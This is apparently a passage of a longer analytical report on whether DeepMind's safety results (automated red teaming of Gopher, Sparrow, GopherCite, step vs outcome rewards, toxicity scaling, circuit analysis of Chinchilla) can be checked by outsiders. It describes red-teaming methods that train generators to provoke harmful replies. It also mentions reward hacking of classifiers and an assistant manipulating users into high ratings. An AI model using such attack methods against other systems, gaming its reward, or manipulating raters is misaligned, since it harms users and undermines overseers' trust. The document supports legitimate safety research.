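Changing only the target can make a big difference. When Srivastava and colleagues kept the same generator and classifier but varied the target, the rate for their most aggressive questions ranged from 44.90% to 74.49%. In DeepMind's own test, switching to a smaller generator, a Gopher with 7 billion weights, moved the zero-shot rate only from 3.7% to 4.3%, but both generators had learned from the same text, while GPT-2 had learned from different text.

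The effect of the classifier is harder to judge. On the provoked conversations, DeepMind's classifier and an earlier one by the creators of the collection were about equally accurate, at 84.5% and 85.1%. Perez and colleagues preferred their own because it had a much higher F1 score, 87.5 against 80.8. F1 is a measure of how well a classifier finds the texts it is looking for:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + errors)

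The printed scores can't show how differently the two classifiers would have rated the same replies, because they must come from different test texts or count different things as a hit. DeepMind's classifier got 15.5% of its test texts wrong and had an F1 of 87.5%, so it must have correctly flagged 54% of all its test texts as offensive. At least 54% of them were therefore offensive. The other classifier got 14.9% wrong and had an F1 of 80.8%, so it correctly flagged 31%. It can't have missed more than 14.9%, so at most 46% of its test texts were offensive.

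In *HarmBench*, a standard test for comparing red-teaming methods, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) varied how long target models' replies could be. This alone changed success rates by up to 30% under a scoring method common in earlier papers, which looks for particular phrases in the reply. They called comparisons between papers "effectively meaningless" because nobody had standardised the length.

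To compare Gopher with BlenderBot, someone would have to ask both the same questions and score all the replies with the same classifier. A query interface to Gopher would have been enough for that.

### Findings that only DeepMind could check

Some of the paper's other results depend on Gopher's training text, MassiveText. Perez and colleagues searched the replies to the 500,000 questions for passages that Gopher had memorised. They counted a reply as a leak if 13 words in a row matched a passage in MassiveText, ignoring capital letters and missing punctuation. They found 1,709 leaks, about one in 300 replies. In 821 of them, the matching passage occurred only once in MassiveText, so text doesn't have to be repeated for a model to memorise it.

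Without MassiveText, someone who had Gopher's weights could have generated the replies again but couldn't have searched the training text for their sources. Anyone with the replies could still have googled the 13 words, which is how the DeepMind team found some of the source documents. But a web search can't prove that a passage was missing from the training text or show how often it occurred there.

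The same problem affects the tests for personal information. Of 100,000 replies to generated requests for a phone number, 3,206 contained one. These included 2,790 different numbers, 479 of which were in the training text. Seventy-two of those occurred there exactly once, and some were real mobile numbers. In a similar test, Gopher produced 825 different numbers in the format of a US Social Security number. Only 32 were in the training text, and 31 of those were obvious fakes such as 123-45-6789. An outsider could have recognised the obvious fakes but could not have known that 793 of the 825 numbers were absent from the training text. Perez and colleagues counted access to the training text among the advantages that a company's own testers have over outside attackers.

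Outsiders could still test the method behind these findings on a model whose training text is public. That would show whether generated questions are a good way to find memorised text, though not how much Gopher had memorised.

Another test required access to Gopher but not to its training text. The team had the generator write question templates and names of groups of people, then compared how offensively Gopher replied about each group. Gopher was more often offensive about white men, for example, than about Jains. Perez and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the chatbot's prompt, which included instructions to be respectful and inclusive. Only DeepMind could check this directly, by changing the prompt and asking Gopher the same questions again.

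### What other researchers did with the method

The method had spread before the New York replication. In May 2023, Lee, Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University and the Korean internet company NAVER used zero-shot generation with two open-weight models in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. BLOOM wrote 1 million questions and OPT-66B wrote 500,000. The researchers objected that DeepMind's method sends every question in the pool to the target model, which is impractical if the model's owner limits queries. They used the scores of past questions to predict which one to try next. In one test, with a limit of 20,000 queries to BlenderBot, a version of their method that also edited the questions found more than three times as many failures as the methods they compared it with.

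A more basic limitation is that DeepMind's method needs a classifier that already recognises the harm. Stephen Casper and colleagues addressed this in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023). They sampled a wide range of the target model's outputs, decided from those samples what counted as harmful, and trained a classifier to recognise it before attacking the model.

Repetitive questions have attracted the most attention. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, reran DeepMind's zero-shot, few-shot and reinforcement learning methods with a small GPT-2 as the generator. They confirmed that plain reinforcement learning settles on a few questions that work. They also confirmed DeepMind's finding that a stronger drift penalty gives more variety but fewer offensive replies.

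To solve this, they added a bonus for randomness and another for novelty to the generator's reward for getting an offensive reply. The novelty bonus is higher the less a question resembles earlier ones in wording and meaning. This produced more varied questions without lowering the success rate. The success rate rose when the target was a chatbot that followed instructions.

Hong and colleagues also found 196 questions that drew replies that a classifier rated toxic from a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. Some of the published examples are unconvincing. In one, the chatbot explains that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives this a 94% probability of being toxic. The reply is unhelpful, but few people would call it toxic. A generator trained with rewards from a classifier will also find the classifier's mistakes, and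 this applies to DeepMind's original experiment too.

By 2025 there were enough variants of the method to need a comparison. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) credited Perez and colleagues with being the first to use reinforcement learning for red teaming, and published code for five methods, of which DeepMind's was the simplest. They ran everything on one consumer graphics card, with GPT-2 as both generator and target. They named the lack of larger targets as their main limitation and attributed it to the cost of computing. Their results may not hold for large models, but a group with one graphics card could not have used Gopher's weights even if DeepMind had released them.

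Mazeika and colleagues had more computing power and compared 18 methods on 33 models, using two of DeepMind's methods, zero-shot and few-shot generation, as baselines. They reimplemented both from the descriptions in DeepMind's paper, with small changes to suit their test. Their work is better evidence than the New York study that the paper was detailed enough to work from, at least for these two simpler methods. They left out the supervised and reinforcement learning versions because fine-tuning a generator for each of their hundreds of harmful behaviours would have taken too much computation. They also left out the tests for memorised text, contact details and bias, which didn't fit their format.

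The old methods did moderately well. Zero-shot generation succeeded about a quarter of the time, no better than making the harmful request directly. Few-shot generation averaged 38% on the 21 models tested with both methods, compared with about 30% for zero-shot. The best attack averaged 54%, though on a slightly different set of models.

Few-shot generation did better than expected against a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist that best attack. The training cut the best attack's success rate from 69.5% to 5.5%, but cut that of few-shot generation only from 62.0% to 43.5%. A method from 2022 had exposed a gap in a new defence, and the test did not require Gopher.

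Two papers from 2026 build on this approach. *TriPlay-RL* credits the early work with showing that automation was feasible, but criticises it for lacking variety and needing too many queries. It trains attacking and defending models together, as Perez and colleagues had suggested in 2022. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and compares the result with the same model's zero-shot attacks. DeepMind made essentially the same comparison with Gopher.

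## Sparrow and GopherCite: results built on human ratings

Other groups could repeat DeepMind's automated red teaming fairly easily because a program judged the replies, and they could train a similar program on public data. For Sparrow and its predecessor GopherCite, DeepMind paid people to judge thousands of replies, trained reward models on their verdicts, and then paid people again to test the finished systems. Anyone checking these results therefore has to examine the raters as well as the models.

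### How raters shaped Sparrow

Sparrow began as Chinchilla with a prompt and improved through rounds of rating and retraining. Glaese and colleagues first broke their goal of a helpful, correct and harmless assistant into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand on its own. They based the rules about harm on existing research rather than on Chinchilla's mistakes, because the prompted model seldom said anything harmful unless a user provoked it. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice.

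Raters tried to make the model break a rule, then marked on a five-point scale whether it had. When raters compared replies, the model also wrote the user's side of the conversation, and the raters picked the best continuation at each turn. If a reply came with a passage from a web page, they also marked whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it.

The rule reward model is a copy of Chinchilla fine-tuned to judge whether Sparrow followed a particular rule in a conversation. It reads the conversation and then a yes-or-no question about the rule, and the score is the probability it gives to "Yes". Because the question states the rule, a single model can handle all 23 rules.

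Sparrow's reinforcement learning also required conversations to train on. Some began with questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Others began with conversations with raters, cut off at a random turn, or with hostile questions that Chinchilla generated using the zero-shot red-teaming method. Sparrow also generated both the user's and the assistant's turns in some conversations.

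The reward models did a second job when Sparrow answered a user, choosing the best of its eight draft replies. The score for each draft was

e^p / (e^p + e^m) × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

where p is the draft's preference score, m is the average preference score on other data, and Rᵢ is the estimated probability that the draft follows rule i. The second factor is a geometric mean, which punishes one flagrant violation more than an ordinary average does. If a draft scores 0.99 on 22 rules and 0.001 on the last, the ordinary average is 0.95 but the geometric mean is 0.73. During reinforcement learning DeepMind used the ordinary average, so a single violation mattered less there.

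### Sparrow's main results

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a given rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind's announcement, the original prompted model broke rules about three times as often. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out four about helpfulness and a catch-all rule against harm. In a separate comparison of training methods, rewarding the model only for replies that raters preferred made it break rules more often. Adding the hostile questions and the rewards for following rules lowered the rate.

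The average includes five rules on which training did not help: those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical claims or stereotypes, and that many of the preference raters had never worked with the rules and may have picked replies that broke them. They also said they had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being.

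A shortage of data can't by itself explain the five failures, given the paper's own counts. Raters gave 1,168 ratings on medical advice and 1,022 on legal advice, but only 284 on sexual aggression and 517 on threats, and neither of the last two rules is among the failures. Those two rules may have been easier to follow.

The other headline figure is that when Sparrow supplied evidence for its answer to a factual question, raters found the answer plausible and the evidence sufficient 78% of the time. Sparrow supplied evidence for 84% of factual questions.

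The 78% rests on 220 replies. The paper gives a margin of 2.8 percentage points and calls it a 90% interval, but the formula printed with it gives

1.645 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 220) = 0.046

or 4.6 points. The printed margin leaves out the factor of 1.645, as do the margins for the other six models in the same table. The corrected interval runs from about 73% to 83%. Prompted Chinchilla, when it decided for itself whether to search, already managed 70%, though it supplied evidence less often. A version with fine-tuning and the same choice among eight drafts, but no reinforcement learning, reached 76%. With margins this wide, the data can't show that reinforcement learning improved the evidence beyond what the fine-tuned version achieved.

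An answer can have supporting evidence and still be wrong. In a smaller study, some of the researchers fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and judged its answers true or mostly true about 80% of the time. They warned that mistakes are not hard to find if you look for them.

### Specific rules against one general rule

The most useful finding for other developers was that raters and reward models do better with specific rules than with a general instruction to avoid harm. To test this, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with prompted Chinchilla. In about half, raters tried to make the model break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break the general instruction. Other raters then judged the conversations.

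Raters agreed more when judging specific rules than when judging the general rule. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.53 for whether a conversation had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general rule.

The researchers also trained two classifiers on the same conversations. One took the specific rule as input along with the conversation, and the other sorted conversations into safe and unsafe. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, the first classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

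The classifiers also differed in how they produced their answers, which may explain some of the advantage of the classifier that was given the rules. It answered in words, using what Chinchilla had already learned about language, while the other used a new output layer trained from scratch. The experiment used only 538 conversations. If DeepMind had released them, an outside group could have tested both classifiers with the same kind of output on a small open-weight model.

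### How training amplified bias

A model can follow a rule against stereotypes in every reply and still be biased overall, for instance by rarely mentioning women when asked about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues used three public sets of questions to look for such patterns. In a typical question, the model reads that the mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car, and has to identify who "she" is.

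Their bias score counts the answers that reinforce a stereotype (R) and those that go against it (C):

s = 2R / (R + C) − 1

The score is 1 if every answer reinforces a stereotype, −1 if every answer goes against one, and 0 if they balance. On the Winogender set, the score rose from 0.06 for prompted Chinchilla to 0.10 after reinforcement learning.

The BBQ question set includes questions that cannot be answered from the information given, so the correct reply is "I don't know". For these, the researchers multiplied s by the share of questions on which the model gave another answer. The product rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on average and went up in 10 of 11 categories.

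The bias score seems to have risen because the trained model gave an answer much more often when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Chinchilla correctly declined to answer 87% of these questions, but the trained model declined only 65%. Dividing each bias score by its error rate gives s = 0.05/0.13, or about 0.38, before training and 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29, after it. The division is rough because these are averages over categories, but it suggests that the trained model's answers didn't lean more strongly towards stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues also attributed much of the increase to the model answering more often.

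DeepMind had to give the model five worked examples before each BBQ question, because without them the prompted model declined to answer any of the questions. The test therefore shows a bias that users might not have seen in ordinary conversation. Since the questions are public, anyone who could query Sparrow could have repeated the test with and without the examples.

### GopherCite

Sparrow's use of evidence came from GopherCite, which DeepMind described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite uses the full-size Gopher. It sends each question to Google Search, reads long extracts from the results, and writes an answer followed by a page title and a quotation. During the quotation, the software blocks any token that would depart from the source, so GopherCite can't make up a quote.

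To train GopherCite, DeepMind prompted Gopher with a few examples, had raters pick out the good answers, and fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 of them. It then trained a reward model with 7 billion weights on 33,242 comparisons between answers, and used that model for reinforcement learning and to choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers.

The raters who supplied the training data had to agree with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test cases, and 24 of the first 100 candidates passed. This screening kept the data consistent, but it also meant the reward model learned the researchers' idea of a good answer. The same pool of raters also judged one of the two main tests.

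An answer passed if raters found it a plausible reply and thought the quotation was enough to show that it was true. GopherCite passed on 80% of 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Human-written reference answers to the same questions passed 83.5% of the time. On 121 questions from ELI5, which need longer explanations, GopherCite passed 67% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped on ELI5, but the best result on Natural Questions came from the version without it.

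GopherCite could also say "I don't know" when the reward model's score was low. When it declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its pass rates on the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

Menick and colleagues cautioned that a supported answer is not necessarily true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59% of GopherCite's answers passed the usual test, but only 22% were both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

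Glaese and colleagues later retested GopherCite on the ELI5 questions, using the same procedure, to compare it with Sparrow. It passed on 59% of them, down from 67%. Both tests used 121 questions and had margins of error of about 7 points, so the difference could be chance. Only DeepMind could have done this reproduction, which gives an idea of how much a score based on human ratings can vary when the model hasn't changed.

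### What DeepMind published

| Material | Sparrow | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or rating criteria | All 23 rules, with their sources | Full definitions of "plausible" and "supported" |
| Prompts | Published | Published |
| Instructions to raters | Descriptions and pictures of the tasks | Complete wording |
| Rated replies from the tests | 200 ordinary conversations, with the researchers' ratings of correctness | Answers to both sets of test questions, with the raters' labels |
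| Ratings used for training | Counts only | Counts only |
| Reward models and final models | Withheld | Withheld |

Outsiders can check GopherCite's main result better than Sparrow's. Without running the model, anyone can read GopherCite's answers to the test questions and decide whether they agree with the raters. If new raters approved only 70% of the Natural Questions answers, that would count against the reported 80%.

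Nobody outside DeepMind can do the same for Sparrow's 8%, because DeepMind published only a few of the conversations in which raters attacked it. The 200 conversations it released don't help much, since the raters in those weren't trying to make Sparrow break rules. In one of the published attacks, a user describes a red, watery eye and asks whether it could be an infection. Sparrow replies that it could be, but that it is not a doctor and the user should see one. The rater marked this as probably breaking the rule against medical advice, while the researchers wrote in the caption that Sparrow avoided a diagnosis. A different set of raters might have produced a rate well above or below 8%.

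Without the reward models, outsiders also can't tell how far Sparrow learned to follow the rules and how far it learned to exploit the rule model's mistakes. To measure this, a researcher would compare the rule model's scores with new human judgements of the same replies. Sparrow's rule model had 70 billion weights, so few groups could have run it. GopherCite's reward model had a tenth as many, took up about 14 gigabytes, and would have fit on one good graphics card. Releasing it would have meant releasing a fine-tuned copy of a smaller Gopher, but not the large one.

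Outside researchers needed the final models, or at least an interface to them, to answer questions about new behaviour, such as whether Sparrow would hold up against attacks its raters hadn't thought of or how biased it was in other languages.

### What other developers used

Sparrow's rules were among the easiest parts to reuse. In May 2023 Anthropic published the constitution for its chatbot Claude, a list of principles used in training, and credited one group of them to Sparrow's rules. The rule against specific legal advice appears almost word for word, including the exception for general questions about the law. Anthropic rewrote DeepMind's prohibitions as instructions for choosing the better of two replies, and had a language model choose instead of a human rater. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind its principles.

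This is good evidence that a competitor found the rules useful, but it doesn't confirm DeepMind's results. Anthropic could adopt a sensible rule about legal advice whether or not that rule had reduced violations in Sparrow. In DeepMind's own tests, the legal advice rule was one of those that training hadn't helped Sparrow follow.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which discusses Sparrow as related work, is closer to Sparrow's training method. It breaks down a good reply into small true-or-false statements, such as that a refusal contains a short apology. A language model judges each statement, and the combined result becomes part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The main practical difference from Sparrow is that this method needs far fewer human ratings, so DeepMind's missing ratings mattered less to anyone using it.

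Research on citations also continued without GopherCite. OpenAI's WebGPT and Google's LaMDA, which both back their answers with web sources, came out while Menick and colleagues were still working on GopherCite. In 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues at Princeton University published ALCE, a benchmark that tests whether a model's citations support its answers. It uses public questions, including some from ELI5, and an automatic check instead of paid raters. On the ELI5 questions, even the best models they tested lacked complete support for their answers about half the time. Researchers can use ALCE to compare new systems with each other, but not with GopherCite, which they cannot run.

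Outsiders could train reward models on other sets of human preferences. In 2022 Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons between chatbot replies, more than twice as many as went into Sparrow's preference models. They record which reply a rater judged more helpful or less harmful, but not which rule a bad reply broke. In 2023 a group at Peking University released BeaverTails, a dataset that labels answers by 14 kinds of harm. It is the closer substitute for DeepMind's rule ratings, and researchers could use it to test fairly whether specific labels train better classifiers than a single label for harm.

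### Rewarding the reasoning or the answer

DeepMind also used human ratings to study how to train models to reason. Developers can reward a model that solves problems in steps either for a correct final answer, which is easy to check, or for each correct step, which usually requires a person to read the solution. The choice matters for safety because a model rewarded only for results may reach them by methods that people can't follow or wouldn't approve of.

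Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared process-based and outcome-based feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They fine-tuned Chinchilla on GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems with written solutions. They then measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among correctly answered problems, the share with at least one wrong step.

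They trained two reward models. The outcome model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The step model learned to predict whether all the steps so far were correct, using labels from people who marked the first serious mistake in each solution.

| Training method | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
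|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Step model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the step model | Step model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

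The type of feedback made little difference to the final answers, but the model trained only on final answers reasoned much worse than the one that imitated written solutions. In one example, it correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

The outcome model did almost as well as the step model at avoiding faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer in advance. They also warned that the result might be specific to arithmetic, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other settings bad behaviour can produce good results, as when an assistant manipulates its users into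 giving it high ratings.

The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 3.4% error rate would be 0% if a solution counted as wrong only when both raters found a mistake, and 6.8% if one rater was enough. The step model also relied on outcome training. DeepMind had only 1,560 solutions with step labels, so it started from the finished outcome model and adjusted it slightly.

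Six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found instead that step labels produced much better reward models. The study used a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics) and more step labels (about 800,000, against DeepMind's 9,856). When the step model picked the best of many candidate solutions, 78% of its choices were correct. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams it scored 73%, compared with 64% for the outcome model and 61% for a majority vote.

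These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They had the large step model label the same solutions by step and by outcome, and step labels still gave better results at every amount of data. But outcome labels worked better when they came from the large model than from a program that checked only the final answer, because the large model could reject solutions that were right by luck. Part of the advantage of step labels therefore comes from not counting those solutions as correct.

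The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. OpenAI tested only how well a reward model picks among finished solutions. It did no reinforcement learning and didn't have people count the faulty steps behind right answers, so it didn't test DeepMind's results on reasoning errors. The studies' results on final answers do differ, but OpenAI changed the model, the difficulty of the problems and the amount of feedback all at once, so its study couldn't show which change caused the difference.

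OpenAI released its step labels but DeepMind did not, and neither company released its model's weights. Comparing the two cases therefore helps show how useful labels are without weights. Other groups trained step models on OpenAI's data. In 2024 Alibaba's Qwen team published *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find the first mistake in a solution. A Qwen model fine-tuned on OpenAI's labels beat the other open step models the team tested. DeepMind's set was much smaller and covered easier problems, but releasing it would have let outsiders train step models on both kinds of data and compare them.

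The best open evidence on the disagreement came from *Math-Shepherd* (2024), in which Peiyi Wang and colleagues replaced human step labels with automatic ones. They had a model continue from each step many times and scored the step by how often the continuations reached the right answer. The step model beat the outcome model by more on MATH than on GSM8K, which they noted fits both earlier studies. Problem difficulty therefore probably explains much of the disagreement. But the automatic labels measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct.

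Later work has supported DeepMind's result on final answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible solutions, learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally harder than learning from steps, though it may need more data, by a factor that grows only moderately with the number of steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model trained largely with rewards for correct final answers, and reported that its attempts to use models that score individual steps had not worked well. An early version trained without any written examples solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed languages. DeepMind had seen something similar on a small scale in 2022.

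Open research has made a good case that outcome rewards are enough to get right answers when a program can check them, and that step labels help most in choosing among solutions to hard problems. It hasn't settled which kind of feedback produces more trustworthy reasoning, which was DeepMind's original safety question. People tend to miss this distinction when they cite the two studies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, cites both for the claim that step models are more reliable than outcome models, though the DeepMind study found the two about equally good.

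## Toxicity, model size and circuits: results that needed the weights

Outside researchers could study reward models by training their own. They had fewer options when a finding concerned DeepMind's language models themselves, such as how the six Gopher models differed or which parts of Chinchilla determined its answer to an exam question.

### Toxic text at six model sizes

Rae and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, an online classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The researchers took about 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of English web text, and had each of the six models continue every opening 25 times.

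More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, especially in the larger models, though the effect levelled off at about 7.1 billion weights. In one example, the prompt called a politician a racist and a sexist. The model with 44 million weights produced a muddled news story, which had a toxicity score of 0.10. The model with 1.4 billion continued the list of insults and scored 0.59. Larger models are better at matching the text that comes before, including abuse. When the models wrote without a prompt, the average score was between 0.07 and 0.08 at every size, a little below the training text's 0.10.

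The averages for prompted text appear only in plots. For a different measure, the highest score to expect among 25 continuations, the paper gives numbers:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Other prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher family, 44 million | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 117 million | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 417 million | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
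| 280 billion | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| DeepMind's 1.4 billion model with other training text (C4) | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Size made little difference by this measure, and Rae and colleagues concluded that the training text probably matters more. The two models at the bottom are about as big as the 1.4-billion-weight Gopher, but the unprompted scores of these three models range from 0.30 to 0.48, a wider spread than across all six Gophers. Bigger models are therefore more toxic only in the sense that they follow toxic prompts more closely.

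The models in the family also differed slightly in ways other than size. DeepMind used lower learning rates and bigger batches for the larger models, and it stored the weights of the two largest in a less precise number format that turned out to hurt Gopher's performance. In the table, the score for non-toxic prompts drops from 0.47 to 0.42 between 1.4 and 7.1 billion weights, which is where the format changes, though that may be a coincidence. To check, an outsider would have to retrain the 7.1-billion-weight model in the other format, and would need MassiveText more than the weights to do it.

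Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text. Each model read up to 20 labelled comments from CivilComments, a public collection, and then judged new ones. The score is the chance that a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The smaller models did about as well as guessing or worse, while the largest reached about 0.76, still well below classifiers built for the job. Gopher tended to mark harmless comments about Muslims as toxic and to miss toxic comments about atheists.

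Together, the two findings gave Rae and colleagues another reason to deal with harms after pretraining, because removing toxic text beforehand may make a model less abusive but also worse at detecting abuse.

In their own tests, the prompt that asks for a respectful assistant stopped toxicity from rising with size. From 117 million weights upwards, toxicity tended to fall slightly, except on the most toxic prompts. Researchers at Anthropic (Askell and colleagues, 2021) also found that prompting stops toxicity from rising with size, using their own models and a different classifier. This is a good replication, but Anthropic hadn't released its models either.

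The results on bias were less consistent. Rae and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to male and female words after an occupation, as in "The nurse was a". They found no consistent link between gender bias and model size, and changing "was" to "is" altered the trend. On Winogender, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy rose from 53% in the smallest model to 71% in the largest, but Gopher still did worse when the right answer went against a stereotype. Larger models also predicted tweets in African American English better than small ones did, but this did not close the gap with tweets in white-aligned English.

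### Repeating the toxicity tests on open families

A single open model gives only one toxicity score at one size. Comparing unrelated open models of different sizes shows little about the effect of size, because their training text also differs. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of only 0.015 between size and toxicity across the pretrained models they tested, which means size accounted for about 0.02% of the variation.

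Within Pythia alone, an open family whose members share their training text and most of their settings, average toxicity rose with model size and levelled off near 2.8 billion weights. Each model continued 5,000 English prompts ten times, and Perspective API scored the continuations. The models with more than a billion weights scored at least 0.3 standard deviations above the smallest, which has 70 million. The 2.8-billion and 12-billion models differed by less than 0.1.

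The closest open test of the Gopher result, by Jain and colleagues, agrees with it fairly well. But they took some of their English prompts from the Pile, the collection that Pythia was trained on. Larger models memorise more, so part of the rise in toxicity may come from models recalling how a toxic document continued.

Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) reported a similar but less regular pattern. The average score was about 0.106 for the models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights and 0.128 for the one with 65 billion. With an added instruction to complete the sentence politely and respectfully, the smallest model's score fell to 0.081 but the largest model's rose to 0.141. DeepMind and Anthropic had found the opposite with their prompts, though DeepMind's was much longer and included a sample conversation. The paper also noted that Chinchilla and Gopher had not differed in toxicity despite their different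 sizes, and suggested that toxicity may be linked to size only within a model family.

They also warned that they had no control over Perspective API, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. Releasing Gopher's weights wouldn't have solved this, because someone who ran Gopher again after the classifier had changed could get different scores for the same text.

The bias result replicated better. On Winogender, the accuracy of Meta's models rose from 66% at 7 billion weights to 77.5% at 65 billion. The largest model scored highest on "they", then "she", then "he", the same order as Gopher. It also did worse when the correct answer went against a stereotype.

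Both open studies measured how much toxic text models produce, so neither repeated the result on recognizing it. The recognition test would be straightforward to repeat, because the comments are public and Rae and colleagues printed the wording of the question. But Gopher's clearest improvement came at 280 billion weights, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion.

For the production result, by contrast, DeepMind could have let outsiders check most of the trend without releasing Gopher itself. The rise had ended by 7.1 billion weights, and many more groups could have run a model of that size.

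### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Researchers studying a trend can substitute a family of open models for another family, but a substitute is harder to find when they want to know what happens inside one network. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

Circuit analysis means finding the few components of a network that produce a particular behaviour and working out what each one does. Researchers hope it can detect a model that behaves well while hiding a different aim, which behavioural tests alone might miss. Earlier work had used small models, including a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know whether the same techniques would work on a model hundreds of times bigger.

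The task required a large model. When scored by answer letter, Chinchilla got 68% right, while models from the same family with 1 and 7 billion parameters got 25% and 26%, no better than guessing. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better, at 32%, when scored on the text of the answers. It had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter. The study therefore focused on how the model matches answers to letters and left aside how it knows which answer is right.

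Chinchilla has 80 layers. Each contains 64 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and one MLP, a block that processes each token's information separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of each possible next token:

score of "A" = w_A · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅₂₀₀) / s

Here c₁ to c₅₂₀₀ are the outputs of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, w_A is a list of weights for the token "A", and s is a scaling factor. Since the score is a sum, the researchers could calculate each component's contribution directly.

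Across 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the direct push towards the correct letter. To check that these components cause the answer, the team used activation patching. They ran Chinchilla on two questions with different correct letters, then replaced the 45 components' activations in the first run with those from the second. This mostly switched the answer to the second question's letter.

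The heads fell into four rough groups:

- Correct letter heads draw information from the label of the right answer.
- Uniform heads draw about equally on all four labels.
- Single letter heads concentrate on one label, whether or not it is correct.
- Amplification heads seem to strengthen an answer that earlier components have already chosen.

The correct letter heads received the closest study. An attention head computes one list of numbers, the query, at the current token and another, the key, at each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that token. If B is correct, the query of a correct letter head at the end of the question roughly encodes "the second item", and so does the key at the label B. The head then copies the letter B into the running total. Heads earlier in the network supply the information about which item is correct,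 which they extract from the text of the answers.

After subtracting the average query and key, the researchers could describe each query and key with three numbers instead of the usual 128, without losing performance. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron.

### What the explanation left out

Part of what the heads use is specific to the letters A, B, C and D, so they don't simply track an item's position in a list. When the team replaced these labels with random capital letters, the three-number version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

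The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched one at a time, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They also traced only the last part of the circuit in detail and marked several of the connections in their diagram as unproven. They described the results as mixed, which is fair because the techniques worked on a large model but produced an incomplete explanation of even one narrow task.

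An outsider who could only query Chinchilla could have measured how well it answers multiple-choice questions, but could not have seen what any attention head was doing. Even inside DeepMind, reading and replacing the model's activations during a run required changes to the model software, and Lieberum and colleagues thanked two of Chinchilla's developers for accommodating those changes.

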